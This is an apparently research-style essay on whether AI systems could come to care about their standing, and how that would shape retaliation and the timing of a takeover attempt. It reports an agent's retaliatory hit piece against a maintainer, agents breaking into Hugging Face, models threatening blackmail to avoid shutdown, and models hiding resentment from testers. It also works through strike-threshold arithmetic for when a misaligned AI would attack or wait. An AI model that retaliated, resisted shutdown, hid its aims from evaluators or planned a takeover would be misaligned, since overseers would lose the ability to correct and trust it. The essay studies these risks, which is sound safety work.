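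Nobody knows which of these an agent would learn. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is very unclear how an AI's goals would relate to its training environments if alignment failed. It also says that making AIs less spiteful could backfire, because misaligned competitors might offer worse deals to an AI they didn't expect to retaliate. Tough bargainers in Little and Zeitzoff's model likewise got better offers. The Center still judges reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm, partly because other agents would have to notice the change before they could exploit it.

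Developers also compete with each other, and customers abandon models that perform badly. This selects for models that sell, but a model can sell well without caring whether customers choose it.

### Whether human pride is an accident

The case against expecting an AI to care about its standing begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An extremely capable AI might want only to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom grants that a member of an intelligent social species might resent free-riders or care about its reputation and appearance, but argues that an artificial mind need not care about these things for their own sake, even slightly. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women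 in torn dresses. The artists had assumed that aliens would be attracted to what attracted them. Someone who thinks an AI must find it degrading to take orders from less intelligent beings may be making the same mistake.

The thesis implies that an AI without pride is possible, but also that a very intelligent AI could have a great deal of it. Which one a company gets depends on how it trains the system. Bostrom also thought that simple goals would be easier to build in than humanlike ones. That was reasonable when people imagined programmers writing a goal into the code. It is less convincing for systems that learn from human writing, where it is much easier to produce an AI with a humanlike character than one whose only goal is to count grains of sand.

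Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a fuller argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Curiosity helps animals because useful knowledge often turns up in unexpected places. But an agent can also estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, learn from experience which oddities are worth investigating, and look into those without enjoying it. Human curiosity is one way to find useful knowledge, and not an especially efficient one.

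An agent that already does the job by calculation has no reason to add the emotion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering a person a pill that would make him delighted whenever he opened a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but the pill wouldn't make him better at buying groceries, and he might end up standing in the parking lot opening and closing the door. The promise of happiness wouldn't persuade an AI that wants titanium cubes either, because it would expect a happier version of itself to make fewer cubes.

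They say the same argument applies to honor. An insult makes a person want to retaliate, and this protects him from future challengers. An AI could protect itself by working out when retaliation is worthwhile. Suppose retaliating does the AI 2 units of harm and lowers the chance that each later opponent will challenge it from 50 percent to 20 percent. If a challenge does it 4 units of harm, retaliating prevents an average of 1.2 units per later opponent, so it is worthwhile if the AI expects to meet at least two more. With one opponent left, the AI would let the insult go, whereas a man with a strong sense of honor would retaliate even if he were leaving town the next day.

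This is a good reason to think that intelligence alone won't make an AI proud, but a weaker reason to think that training won't. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to AIs that don't start with "some seed of care", and they concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. Imitating human writing could supply such a seed. They add that an AI that began with a humanlike drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. It would do so if it cared only about the drive's results. If it cared about its honor for its own sake, it would have the same reason to protect that value as the cube-maker has to protect its love of cubes.

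They also expect any values an AI acquires to be strange, and to match human emotions only loosely. That seems likely, but a strange concern for standing could still matter. A system might, for example, care about how often other programs call on it for help, which is not part of any human code of honor. If developers diverted those calls to a newer model, the system might act as if it had suffered a loss.

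### What developers ask for

At least one developer, Anthropic, has written down how it would like its model to relate to other people's opinions. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, the company hopes that Claude will have a settled sense of its own worth that doesn't depend on approval, performance or avoiding mistakes. It wants Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. *The Machines Lack Honour* quotes a passage in which the company says Claude should refuse to do plainly wrong things because its own values forbid them, "not merely because Anthropic has approved of this behavior."

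In terms of the bargaining model, Anthropic is trying to reduce what Claude loses by yielding. A persona whose worth doesn't depend on approval has little to lose when a user mocks it or a developer overrules it. The same security might weaken a useful restraint, because a system that doesn't need approval won't behave well to get it. This is presumably why the constitution also asks Claude to have good values and not to resist oversight even when it disagrees. Claude may still object openly and decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would.

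*The Machines Lack Honour* contrasts this with OpenAI's approach, which it describes in deliberately blunt terms as treating ChatGPT as a tool with no real preferences. A system without preferences couldn't be humiliated. But training a model to deny having preferences mostly changes what it says about itself, and a model that had learned to defend its standing might keep defending it while reporting, sincerely or not, that it had no preferences.

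A constitution also describes only what a company wants. Training may produce the intended security, or it may produce a persona that has merely learned to describe itself as secure. The model could learn this from its training text, which includes a great deal of writing by people who claim, not always truthfully, that insults don't bother them.

### Honor as a safeguard

The essay proposes that AIs should have more honor. It objects that Anthropic asks Claude to accept oversight and care deeply about people, but offers mainly procedures in return, such as explaining its reasoning and giving Claude ways to disagree. The essay borrows a comparison from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, in which an old-fashioned father tells his child to visit his grandmother because it is his duty. A permissive parent tells the child to go only if he wants to, but suggests that refusing would mean he doesn't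 love her. This parent demands the right feelings as well as the visit, and hides the fact that the child has no choice.

The essay favors AIs that are "fiercely honourable and loyal to institutions that actually deserve it." Such an AI could obey an order to stop even if it thought the order was mistaken, because it regarded obedience as part of its role. Although a proud man loses standing in his own eyes when he gives way, a soldier who takes pride in discipline may gain standing by carrying out an order he dislikes. An AI with that kind of pride would value peace with its overseers more, because accepting correction would raise its standing in its own eyes.

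In a reply to a reader, the essay's author defines honor roughly as a willingness to play by the rules of a system even when this conflicts with other impulses, and explicitly excludes the wish for an untarnished reputation. This definition keeps duty but drops the concern for an audience and the readiness to answer a wrong with force, which were part of honor for duelists and cabinets. In people these traits often occur together. A persona that learned honor from human writing might acquire all of them, and an AI that was loyal to its developers as a matter of honor might take a broken promise from them as a betrayal.

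Readers of *The Machines Lack Honour* raised other objections. One argued that honor enforces norms where there is no authority, by threatening retaliation far out of proportion to the offense, and that a society with laws doesn't need it. The same reader described duty as submission to authority, even bad authority. Another pointed to the Jesuits, whose founder wanted members to let superiors direct them as if moving a dead body. Many countries came to regard the Jesuits as villains. The author agrees that blind obedience is extremely dangerous but thinks AIs that resist correction are too. The proposal leaves much of the problem to the companies, which would have to deserve the loyalty they asked for.

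*Honorable AI* makes a less demanding proposal, which assumes that developers could create an AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations, whatever else it wants. They would offer it a deal in which it prevents anyone from building another such AI for a thousand years, interfering with human life as little as possible, and then gets half the universe and leaves humanity the other half. The AI's honor would have to be intrinsic, because an AI that kept its word only to preserve its reputation would have no reason to share once it was strong enough to take everything.

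A commenter on *Honorable AI* asked why developers couldn't keep making and discarding honorable AIs until one promised it was aligned. Such a search favors liars. Suppose 990 of 1,000 AIs are honorable, but only one of those can truthfully make the promise, while the 10 dishonorable ones will promise anything. Eleven AIs will then make the promise and ten will be lying, even though the method for producing honorable AIs works 99 percent of the time.

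Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could give an AI the right kind of honor. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* they call the human version a "weird, complex, evolutionarily contingent thing", which humanity stumbled into because it was useful most of the time. Even if training made an AI value promise-keeping for its own sake, they expect the details would differ from ours. The AI might feel bound by the exact words of a promise but not by its obvious purpose, or only by promises to beings it regarded as equals. Developers could use small promises to test for some of these differences, but they couldn't safely test whether the AI would keep its word once it was strong enough to break it without consequence.

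## How current AI systems behave when rejected, insulted or overruled

Researchers can insult today's AI systems, reject their work and offer them bad deals, but nobody can yet test how an AI would treat people once it no longer needed them. An angry reply is weak evidence of a concern for standing, since a model trained on human writing can produce one on request. Retaliation would be better evidence if it required the system to give something up, served no assigned goal, depended on who was watching, and persisted when researchers reworded the instructions.

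A system that gives up access, computing time or part of its score to retaliate against someone must either value hurting them more than what it gave up or expect to gain from it later. If the retaliation also does nothing for its assigned task, it is less likely that the system expected a later gain.

A system that cares what people think of it should react more strongly to a rejection that many people can see. But a system that reacts just as strongly in private could still have pride, because the southern students in the Michigan experiments were as aggressive after an insult in an empty corridor as after one that others saw. A stronger reaction in public would not prove pride either, since a system without pride can use a public complaint to put pressure on the person it names.

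Rewording a system's instructions helps to show where its motive for retaliating comes from. If it retaliates when the instructions call it a genius but apologizes when they call it an assistant, a developer can probably stop the retaliation by changing the instructions. A motive that persisted through many such changes would be harder to remove.

These tests also need a control group of polite rejections, because an agent that retaliates after a contemptuous rejection may be reacting to the contempt or to having failed at its task. Suppose an agent retaliates after 12 of 100 contemptuous rejections. If it also retaliates after 11 of 100 polite ones, it is mostly reacting to failure. If it retaliates after only 1 of 100 polite ones, contempt explains nearly all of the retaliation.

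### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python graphing library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to act online with little supervision. Shambaugh described the incident in a series of posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database has copied.

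Coding agents had been flooding projects like matplotlib with poor contributions, so matplotlib's maintainers required that any new code involve a human who understood the change. Shambaugh had noticed that a small change would make matplotlib slightly faster. He wrote it up as an exercise for new programmers, which he says took longer than making the change himself would have. The agent found the exercise, changed the code in three places and measured a speedup of 36 percent. Shambaugh closed the submission on February 11. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that Shambaugh explained that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that the exercise was for human contributors.

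Within about two hours of submitting its code, the agent had searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and published a roughly 1,100-word post attacking him. The post claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It called it discrimination that the project had accepted a 25 percent speedup from him while he refused the agent's 36 percent speedup. It also used personal information the agent had found online and, according to Shambaugh, presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post from the closed submission and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

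The agent described these steps under the heading "Counterattack" in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The lessons it listed included "Fight back" and "Research is weaponizable". It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

A day later, after a public discussion of the attack, the agent posted an apology. It admitted that it had crossed a line. It promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully and to write about the work, not the people. It left the original attack online. The maintainers had decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent.

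### The operator and the character file

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and blog often about its work, and had switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

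The operator claimed they gave it very little guidance beyond that. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said that when the agent told them about the negative reaction, they replied only that it should act more professional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

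The operator also published SOUL.md, the agent's character instructions. The file opened by telling the agent that it was important and "a scientific programming God!" It told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it told the agent not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it, and to push back when necessary. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game.

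OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, so the operator may not have written all of it. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Early on, they had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up some of its attitude.

### Pride, tactics, role or a human hand

The attack is weak evidence of how an AI reacts to rejection if the operator ordered it. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted alone, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent. His evidence includes the speed of the research and writing, and the agent's activity log. He found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into this stretch.

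The log is good evidence that software ran the account, but weaker evidence that the agent attacked unprompted, because an operator could have sent an instruction in a minute. The agent later wrote that its guidance not to waste effort on arguing had come after the incident, which fits the operator's story. But in the same comment it seemed to confuse itself with its operator, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. In an interview in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, he acknowledged that someone could have steered the agent part of the time, but called the operator's denial "more probable than not". That seems reasonable, although the operator had an obvious motive to play down their part.

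If the agent did act alone, it may simply have been trying to get its code accepted. It posted the link where the other maintainers would see it and demanded that they judge the code. Shambaugh compared the attack to tests at Anthropic in 2025, in which models threatened to reveal extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. A model with no pride could make such a threat, because it can't do its work once it is shut down. Longterm Wiki, an online compilation, reports that the agent also suggested closing the submission and reopening it from a different account. If so, that supports the explanation that the agent wanted its code accepted, since changing accounts would get around the rejection without punishing anyone.

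The attack was a poor tactic, though. Shambaugh had rejected the code because an AI had written it, and no argument about his insecurities could change that. The agent could have asked for an explanation, appealed to the other maintainers first, or offered its work to a project with different rules. Arguing for AI contributors' rights also had little to do with making matplotlib faster. But the attack may still have been a tactic, since a system that misjudges people may choose poor ones.

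Wounded pride would explain the tone better, but the attack meets few of the criteria for evidence of pride. The agent compared its own achievement with Shambaugh's, attributed his decision to ego and insecurity, and sought a permanent public record of the wrong. But it gave up almost nothing by attacking him, apart from risking a ban, and the attack may have served its assigned goal of getting code accepted. The attack had an audience, but nobody knows what the agent would have done if Shambaugh had rejected the code in private. The hostility also lasted only about a day. The agent apologized, as proud people sometimes do, but a five-word message from its operator may have prompted the apology.

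The character file explains the tone and timing. Someone or something had told the agent that it was a god of programming and must not let humans bully it, and then a human refused its work because it was an AI. A model that stayed in character would write something like what the agent wrote, especially since its training data probably contained many angry posts by programmers about gatekeeping. Still, the file didn't order the agent to take revenge, and it included a rule against being an asshole. The model went from "push back" to researching a volunteer's life by itself.

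The agent was probably mainly playing its role and clumsily trying to get its code accepted. That explanation would be less reassuring if the agent wrote "Don't stand down" into its own file, because the defiance would then have come partly from the model. A researcher could test this by closing the same submission a hundred times, with the combative lines removed from the file in half of the runs. It would be hard to know which model to test, because the operator kept switching between them.

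### Rejecting unfair offers

Laboratory games can be run repeatedly. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains that a responder who wants only money would never refuse a positive offer, but that people often refuse unfair ones. Refusing resembles fighting rather than accepting a bad settlement, because it leaves both sides with less than the settlement would have given them.

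*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure this tendency in models. The researchers have each model play for sums from 2 to 10, repeat every setup 100 times, and find the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time. They then apply a formula by economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. When a responder gets x and the proposer gets a larger amount y, the deal is worth x - α(y - x) to the responder, where α measures how much the responder minds getting less than the proposer.

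Suppose a model is splitting 10 with another player, and it accepts an offer of 3 but refuses 2. Let α be the weight it gives to each unit by which the other player gets more. Accepting 3 is worth 3 - 4α, accepting 2 is worth 2 - 6α, and refusing is worth nothing, so α must be between one-third and three-quarters. But a model that dislikes unequal splits in general may have the same α as one whose pride is hurt by an offer of 2. One way to tell them apart would be to generate half of the offers at random, since a random offer doesn't express contempt.

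Emotional prompts also affect how models play the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts to induce emotions in models before showing them unfair offers, which they had to accept or reject in one word. Most of the models rejected more offers after prompts that induced sadness or disgust than after neutral ones, as people had in earlier experiments. The paper warns that this agreement may reflect training data, because the game is so widely studied. A model trained on many descriptions of sad people refusing bad offers may reproduce the pattern without anything like sadness. The prompts also induced the emotions before the models saw the offers, so the result doesn't show that a low offer itself upsets a model.

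Smaller differences in wording could matter too. In the basic prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the model has to name the least it would accept out of $100, right after an example in which the responder accepts $40. A model might answer near $40 because of the example. Other versions of the prompt assign the model different personas, which helps check whether a high threshold comes from the model or the persona.

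### Paying to punish

The largest of these experiments tested whether models would give up points to punish someone who treated a third party unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents built on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now old models. Each player watched someone divide 30 points between themselves and another person. The player had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero by spending up to 9 of them, depending on the round.

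All four models punished more than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and the odds for DeepSeek-R1 were about 45 times the human odds. Where a person would punish half the time, o3-mini would punish about 92 percent of the time. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, and their rate of punishment then stayed high. They were less sensitive to the cost than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to pay more.

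After seeing the split, the players also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. The correlation between unpleasant feelings and punishment was 0.19 in people and 0.73 in o3-mini. In a second study, Liu and colleagues asked only some players to report their feelings, and those players punished more. The effect on the odds of punishment was nearly three times as large for DeepSeek-R1 as for people and more than five times as large for DeepSeek-V3, while o3-mini did not differ from people.

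Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that models tend to choose actions that fit a very negative rating they have just given. Either way, asking about feelings made the models more punitive, even though the question should be irrelevant to the decision. Their willingness to punish therefore depends partly on how researchers ask.

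This behavior also looks more like strict enforcement of a rule that splits should be equal than like pride, because nobody had wronged the models and they could do nothing with the points they saved. A model that cared about its own standing should punish more when it is the victim than when it is a bystander, and more still when the offender has mocked it. It should also keep punishing when doing so uses up something it needs, such as computing time for its main task.

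### Insults and apologies

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines "acting distressed" as a model losing its composure when a user is hostile or keeps rejecting its work. The model may call itself a failure, apologize over and over, or give up on the task. It may also become angry or sarcastic and insult the user back. Calmly correcting the work or setting a boundary doesn't count.

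An insulted model might insult the user back, or it might call itself useless and tell the user to find a better assistant. A developer who wants neither reaction can reasonably count both as a loss of composure, but they mean different things for a theory of honor. A model that retaliates behaves somewhat like a man defending his reputation, while one that belittles itself gives up its standing without defending it. If a model lost its composure in 10 percent of hostile conversations, that figure alone wouldn't show whether it retaliated in all of those cases or in none.

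Models also differ in how they behave after another player takes advantage of them. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Mistral played repeated games in which each player could cooperate or defect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly apologized after exploiting the other player or after both had defected. Claude apologized most often after both players had cooperated and after the other player had exploited its cooperation. Apologizing to someone who has just exploited you is close to the opposite of defending your honor, although a player might do it to coax the other into cooperating again.

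One version of the game let the models add compensation to an apology by transferring penalty points. Some models that had exploited their opponents apologized without transferring any, and *From Apology to Action* concludes that apologizing and accepting a penalty were separate decisions. The agent MJ Rathbun similarly apologized but left its attack where anyone searching for Shambaugh could find it. Both apologies like these and angry messages are weak evidence of whether a system holds a grievance.

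### Emotions inside the model

Researchers can also look for emotions in a model's internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many sentences about fear, then subtract the average for neutral sentences to get a direction that represents fear. They can measure how far a new text moves the model's numbers in this direction, or add the direction to those numbers as the model runs, which they call steering.

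Anthropic researchers led by Nicholas Sofroniew used this approach in 2026. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that models represent emotion-like contents as directions of this kind, and mentions other research in which steering changed models' behavior.

Tagliabue and colleagues looked for a direction representing pain inside 25 open-weight models. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described pain: humiliation and exclusion, physical injury, grief, repeated failure, and being forced to act against one's values. The other five, used as controls, covered fear, anger and disgust, bad events, painless bodily sensations, and neutral facts. In the version with natural wording, a random pain sentence scored higher along the direction than a random control sentence at least 93 percent of the time in every model. The method worked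 about as well on models that had only learned to predict text, so the direction probably comes from human writing rather than later training.

In test conversations, the model moved in the pain direction when someone directed harm at it, but not when the user was suffering. The reverse was true for the directions for fear and negative emotion. Steering a model toward pain made it write more about being worthless and a failure than about bodily pain.

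Tagliabue and colleagues then let Qwen 2.5 models choose between buttons. Some buttons would delete the user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers it consists of), or the choosing model's own weights. Without steering, the models chose these destructive options in 0 to 5 percent of trials. Models that the researchers had steered or retrained toward pain chose them in 51 to 94 percent, even when the button offered nothing in return. When the steered 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it picked the harmful one 94 percent of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69 percent, so steering had not simply broken it. Steering toward fear or in a random direction led to far fewer destructive choices.

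These results are better evidence than an angry reply is that a state resembling hurt can make a model destructive. They don't show a desire for revenge, because the user had done nothing to the models, and the models also destroyed themselves and bystanders. Tagliabue and colleagues think that steering mainly disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm. An insult could still be dangerous if it had a similar effect, but steering can affect a model much more strongly than a conversation might.

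Their measure also combines humiliation with broken bones and grief. For a closer test, researchers could build a direction from humiliation alone and measure how far a real insult moved a model along it. They could then steer the model that far and see whether it harmed only the person who had insulted it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent can do serious damage without having been insulted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

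It makes sense for a system that training has rewarded for scoring well to be curious about the scorer, whether or not it cares about being admired. If the agents had acted from wounded pride, we would expect them to have chosen a target that had slighted them, and METR's finding gives no reason to think they did.

The finding supports the view that dangerous AI behavior will mostly come from the pursuit of goals. It doesn't show whether an insult would have made a difference, because the test wasn't designed to insult the agents. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test with two groups of agents, telling one group that everyone had laughed at their last result. If both groups attacked equally often and chose the same targets, the ridicule would have had no visible effect.

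### Systems that hide their aims

A more capable AI might realize that its developers would retrain it if it showed resentment. It would then answer insults calmly for as long as it depended on its developers, but it might behave differently later. Suppose that 10 out of 100 such systems care about their standing, and that 8 of those 10 hide it whenever someone could be testing them. Insulting all 100 would expose only 2. Of the 98 that stay calm, 8 would still care about their standing. That is about 8 percent, only slightly less than the 10 percent before the test.

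Asking a system about its motives is also unreliable, even when it isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. People explaining his behavior in their own words said he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of answers, depending on the version. The language model Gemma 4 12B gave such a motive in 0 to 1 percent of its answers. The model was explaining someone else's behavior, but if it so rarely mentions spite in others, it may also fail to mention its own.

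Developers can sometimes read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, much as historians can read the minutes from Vienna. But Tisza didn't mention one of his main reasons in a closed meeting, and an AI that knew its developers were reading could also leave a reason out. Measurements of a model's internal activity are harder to fake because they don't depend on what the model writes. However, researchers build these measurements from human descriptions of shame and pain, and might miss a less human concern, such as how often other programs ask the system for help.

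The stakes in current tests are also low. A model may put up with an insult in a game only because retaliation isn't worth the trouble. Researchers can't safely give it real power to see whether it would care about its standing. They can simulate that power, but a capable system may recognize the simulation.

A system could also pretend to be proud. If developers hesitated to overrule a model that reacted badly, a model that did not care about its standing would have a reason to act offended, just as a government may claim that its honor forbids a concession it could easily make. Even retaliation that harmed the model's immediate interests might then be calculated to help it get its way later.

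## How a concern for standing would change the timing of an AI takeover attempt

Mathematical models of when a misaligned AI would attack mostly leave out standing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns the same reward in every period it keeps running. While it cooperates, humans may shut it down at any time. If it seizes control, it loses some reward once and is safe from then on. In one example, the AI discounts the future by 1 percent per period and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period. Cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward. Seizing control is worth 99 minus the one-time loss, so the AI attacks if that loss is below about 49.

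Takeover always succeeds in this model, and neither the reward nor the risk of shutdown changes over time, so the AI attacks at once or never. An AI has a better reason to wait if it might fail now and expects its odds to improve.

### The strike threshold

Suppose a successful takeover is worth V to an AI, a failed attempt is worth F, and holding back is worth W. W includes whatever the AI can get by serving peacefully and the chance to strike later. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth pV + (1 - p)F on average. The AI prefers to attack when this is more than W, which happens when p is above (W - F)/(V - F), its strike threshold. If V is 100, F is 0 and W is 40, the threshold is 0.40.

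The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses similar quantities in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He adds the AI's dislike of what it would have to do to win, which he calls inhibition. If an AI could win only by deceiving people it had promised to serve, and disliked this enough to value success at 80 instead of 100, its threshold would rise to 0.50. A sense of honor that includes keeping one's word could therefore hold an AI back.

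Waiting is worth less if the AI may lose its chance in the meantime. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that training might change an AI's goals as a side effect, or that developers might abandon the model for a better one. The post suggests that an AI would weigh this "goal decay" against the improvement in its odds. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of success now and that chance rises by 10 points a year, but each year there is a 30 percent chance that the developers change the AI's goals or shut it down. The AI's overall chance of success is 20 percent if it attacks now, 21 percent if it plans to attack in one year, and 19.6 percent if it plans to attack in two, so it waits a year.

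Even a slight concern for standing can change such a close decision. If the humiliation of submitting for another year reduced the value of waiting by 2, the AI would attack now. If the yearly risk were only 10 percent, waiting a year would be worth 27, and the humiliation would have to reduce that by more than 7 for the AI to attack at once.

### How standing moves the threshold

Standing can enter the calculation in several places. Let h be what the AI loses by continuing to submit, and let g be the value it places on having fought, even if it loses. Its threshold is then (W - h - F - g)/(V - F - g). If h is 15 and g is 10, the threshold falls from 0.40 to about 0.17, so the AI would attack with about a one-in-six chance of winning. The loss from submitting has the larger effect in this example, since it alone would lower the threshold to 0.25, while the value of having fought alone would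 lower it to 0.33.

This calculation holds W fixed at 40, which is reasonable if the AI would otherwise serve peacefully. An AI that plans to fight later can still get the satisfaction of having fought, which also makes waiting more attractive. It would lose that satisfaction only if its developers shut it down before it could act.

If h + g is greater than W - F, the threshold is below zero and the AI would attack even if it were certain to lose. The remarks attributed to Conrad and Franz Joseph about going down with honor describe a preference like this. Such a preference is most likely to matter when the AI has little to look forward to. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI in March 2028 that wants power but has no realistic way to get it. The AI sabotages some safety research but never attempts a takeover, although more capable models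 will soon make it obsolete.

Suppose that AI values holding back at only 5 and has a 1 percent chance of winning. If it doesn't care about standing, it needs a 5 percent chance of winning to justify an attack, so it stays quiet. If it also valued having fought at 10, it would attack. A hopeless revolt by a weak system would therefore be some evidence of pride, although a system that badly overestimated its chances would also revolt.

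A concern for standing can also delay an attempt, because an AI that wants people's respect may dread the public exposure that would follow a failure. If this dread, f, makes failure worse by 20 and the AI has no other concern for standing, its threshold is (40 + 20)/(100 + 20), or 0.50.

Suppose the AI's chance of success starts at 10 percent and rises by 5 points a month, while W stays at 40 because a growing risk of replacement offsets the AI's improving odds. The AI that hates submitting and values having fought would reach its threshold and attack in the second month, the indifferent AI in the sixth, and the one that dreads a humiliating failure in the eighth.

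An AI could both resent submitting and fear the humiliation of a failed attempt. If submitting lowers its payoff by 15 and humiliation would lower it by 20, its threshold is 0.375, close to the 0.40 of an AI with no pride. Developers who looked only at the timing of its attack might conclude that it didn't care about standing. They could learn more by changing who would see a failed attempt, since the AI's fear of exposure should weaken if it expects the failure to stay secret.

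### The case that standing would have no effect

Someone who thinks humiliation has no bearing on timing can accept this arithmetic and set h, g and f to zero. Goldstein explains much without these terms in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining theory of war to AI systems of roughly human-level power. The AI systems' chance of victory should grow as developers give them more data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps. Humans, as the declining side, would have a reason to strike first, and an AI that expected this might attack before they did.

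Goldstein leaves out the motives of particular leaders because nobody can say much about them in advance. He also gives a strategic reason for behavior that might look like pride. An AI may refuse an off switch, even if it doesn't find the idea insulting, because accepting one would weaken it in every later dispute with humans.

Selection might also remove pride before an AI is capable of a takeover. An AI that lashes out whenever someone belittles it will probably do so while it is still weak, and its developers will catch and retrain it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar process for AIs that want high scores, in which each round of punishment produces a more patient version of the same strategy. If this happened with pride, the systems that survived until takeover was possible would be those that could take an insult calmly. Some of them might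 still hold a grievance and act on it once their odds were better.

Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how carefully an early system would decide. One thought that an AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of taking over would be quite rational. Another replied that it might understand the world well but reason poorly about its own values and future selves, because training had not selected for that skill. The second reader seems right, but poor reasoning is only part of the answer. An AI could also act from pride without making an error. If it valued having fought, it could work out its threshold perfectly and still attack at poor odds.

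The better argument for setting the terms to zero is that nobody has shown that any AI has such values. Current evidence doesn't establish what h or g would be for a real system, or even whether they would be positive. The illustration shows how standing could affect an attempt, but gives no reason to expect a large effect.

### Four systems, and what would trigger each

The table compares how four kinds of AI would tend to react if takeover were a serious option: one that is indifferent to standing, one that values reputation only as a tool, one that values standing for its own sake, and a language model playing a proud character.

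| Event | Indifferent to standing | Reputation as a tool | Standing for its own sake | Proud persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its odds are about to fall | Attacks sooner | Attacks sooner | Attacks sooner, and at lower odds if submitting humiliates it | Reacts if the character would |
| A public downgrade leaves its access and future unchanged | No change | No change | May attack sooner, or wait for a safer chance to prove itself | May retaliate, even at hopeless odds |
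| Developers plan to replace it | Attacks sooner if the successor has different goals | Does the same, and has less reason to protect its reputation | Also reacts to how they treat it and whom they prefer | Follows the character's view of replacement |
| Developers plan to retrain it | Attacks sooner if this would change its goals | Attacks sooner if this would change its goals | May also resent the correction | May resist, or simply become another character |
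| Its odds are rising | Waits | Waits and earns trust | Waits if the better odds outweigh the humiliation | May be unable to keep waiting |

A public downgrade is the clearest test of whether an AI cares about its standing, but only if the AI has good reason to believe its prospects are unchanged. Even an AI indifferent to standing would want to know whether customers believed the criticism, since it could later lose access if they stopped trusting it.

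AI as a whole may be getting stronger, as Goldstein expects, while any particular model is going out of date. A model that wants a certain outcome can accept being replaced if its successor wants the same thing and is more likely to achieve it. Redwood Research notes that this reason for accepting replacement is basically unavailable to an AI whose preferences concern itself. Pride is usually a preference of that kind, so a proud model could have reason to act before it is replaced, even if its successor would pursue its other goals. This might not apply if the model took pride in its whole model family.

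An AI that values its reputation only as a tool could become more dangerous shortly before it is replaced, because it behaved well to earn trust it could use later, and it will soon have no use for that trust. An AI that values honor for its own sake might keep its promises to the end, if its idea of honor includes keeping them. The same intrinsic motive that makes humiliation dangerous could therefore restrain the AI when self-interest no longer does.

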